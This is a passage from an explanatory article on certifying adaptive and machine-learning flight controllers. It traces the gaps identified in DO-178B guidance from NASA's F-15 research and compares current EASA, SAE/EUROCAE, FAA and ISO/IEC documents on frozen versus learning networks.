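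NASA could therefore rely on arrangements that no airline would accept. According to Tech Briefs, the network's output at first went only to recording instruments. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the processor that ran the networks as "single-string", meaning it had no backup. The F-15 could fly without that processor, but a damaged airliner might not be able to.

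The paperwork also differed. A developer who copied the 2002 guide's sample specification for a commercial product would start with incomplete evidence, because the sample did not include everything the guide called for in Class A, its strictest class of software.

Jacklin thought the difference was inherent in research, because a research team restricts the flight conditions, equipment and kinds of adaptation so that it can demonstrate an idea in a reasonable time, and leaves the certifiable version to others.

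### The gaps that remained in 2008

Jacklin divided DO-178B's guidance into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive systems: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, records from development, and the overall plan for certification. Jacklin considered the other 19, such as configuration management and coding standards, no harder than usual. The list is a personal assessment, and Jacklin warned that it might be incomplete because no one had yet taken an adaptive system through the process.

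The requirements were a problem because there was no agreed measure of good adaptation. Engineers specify a conventional controller partly by its gain and phase margins, which lose their meaning when the gains keep changing. NASA had found a partial substitute on the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. During flight, NASA added small movements to the controls at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins from the response. The results agreed well with simulation, and Jacklin suggested extending the method to adaptive controllers. Pilots could use it to check the aircraft's current stability, but a certification authority has to decide before the flight.

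DO-178B also expects developers to define their tests, with criteria for passing, before they write any code. Developers of learning controllers usually adjusted the learning gain in simulation until the aircraft behaved well instead, and they seldom recorded the settings that had failed. Those records would be valuable to a certification authority because they could show that a controller works only within a narrow range of gains, which is a warning sign.

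Simulation would have to supply much of the evidence, because testers cannot remove part of a real aircraft's wing to see how a controller responds. DO-178B allowed certification credit for simulation, but the developer had to show that it was accurate enough, and there was no common aircraft model on which to compare controllers. Jacklin proposed testing the learning algorithm by itself on an invented aircraft with one known correct answer. This would show whether the algorithm can learn under ideal conditions, and one that failed could be rejected before further testing.

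Most engineers found Lyapunov proofs hard to follow, and Jacklin doubted that officials would give much weight to an argument that only specialists could check. Even when the mathematics is sound, an official who can't tell whether a proof's assumptions hold for the aircraft has good reason to hesitate.

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, identified a difficulty that better tools would not remove. Software for rescuing an aircraft going out of control must work in rare situations that nobody anticipated and do no harm the rest of the time. Engineers can collect plenty of evidence about normal flight, but that is when the software is least useful.

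### Where the guidance of the 2000s was used later

The guidance influenced later research more than it influenced products. According to Jacklin, the only adaptive flight controllers the FAA had certified by 2008 were those with stored gains. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that adaptive systems had been used in industrial plants and missiles but not in civil aviation. Networks with fixed weights had better prospects. Wilkinson and colleagues presented the fuel gauge developed by Goodrich and Barron Associates as a good example and thought that, with its weights fixed, it raised much the same concerns as a conventional gauge. But in 2020 the AVSI group was still discussing what the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be, which suggests that no such product was yet in service.

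The clearest sign of influence is in the 2016 study itself. Its bibliography includes the 2002 guide, Taylor's book and Kurd and Kelly's papers, and several of its proposed safeguards come from the F-15 period:

- a Lyapunov proof of the learning rule, with its assumptions written down as requirements
- the Confidence Tool, to watch the network in operation
- a dead band that stops the network from learning noise
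- fixed ranges for everything the system may learn, with a fallback if it leaves them.

Wilkinson and colleagues wanted developers to put these limits into the requirements for the whole aircraft system before starting on the software, because they had concluded that software assurance alone could not make an adaptive system safe. They also cautioned that some of the analysis tools their approach needed did not exist.

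Schumann helped to write both the 2002 guide and NASA's 2024 recommendations, in which Agogino and colleagues describe tools for writing precise requirements, analysing training data and monitoring a network in operation. The guidance of the 2000s also covered all three tasks.

### Current rules and drafts

Four documents now matter most to a developer. EASA has proposed a set of specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. The FAA issued a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Outside aviation, ISO/IEC (2025) drafted a technical specification, 42119-3, on verifying and validating AI systems in general.

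| Document | Status | Learning in operation | What recurs from the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA specifications | Published as a proposal in November 2025 | EASA's earlier concept paper excluded it and covered models frozen at approval | Checks on training data, generalisation and robustness |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint industry standard, developed in successive drafts | Drafts cover models trained before use | Written requirements and operating limits for the network |
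| FAA roadmap | A plan issued in 2024, not a set of requirements | Treated separately from systems that have finished learning | The distinction between frozen and learning networks |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Final draft returned to its committee in October 2025 | Included | Formal proofs, simulation and renewed checks after deployment |

The aviation documents thus set nearly the same limit as the 2002 guide. This caution is justified, because none of the work on learning networks gave authorities a general way to approve behaviour that a network has not yet learned.

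The ISO/IEC draft has a wider scope, covering systems that change after deployment. It advises organisations to plan to repeat their analysis when that happens. It also notes that consistent behaviour isn't always desirable in a changing environment, which is close to the opposite of what DO-178B expects. The draft does not prescribe one approach for all AI systems, so an aviation authority could not decide whether to approve a particular controller just because its developers had followed the draft.

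A case study for the EUROCAE working group shows what requirements for a frozen network look like today. In the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a network has to find airport signs in small camera images with an average precision above 95 per cent "under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility". Some old weaknesses remain, since a tester needs to know what counts as normal lighting and an average can hide poor results for a rare sign. A success rate of this order is also far too low to meet a limit of one failure in a billion, so the rest of the aircraft would have to make a missed sign harmless.

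The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written from outside aviation regulation, concludes that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so developers have to rely on testing. It also treats the training data as the real specification of a learned component. This specification is incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. The main evidence available to an authority for a large network is therefore testing, which can't demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. This problem is less serious for networks like those on the F-15, which had few inputs and which engineers can check by other means.

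The National Academies also argue that systems in open environments, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, must continue to adapt. Developers can reconcile this with the rules for frozen networks by collecting new data in service, retraining on the ground and releasing another frozen version. Agogino and colleagues describe this replacement of one static model with another. An authority can then examine each version before it flies, though it has to decide how much of the evidence for the old version still applies to the new one. This process suits a camera that must learn to recognise a new vehicle by next year, but it is too slow to help a pilot whose stabilator has just jammed.
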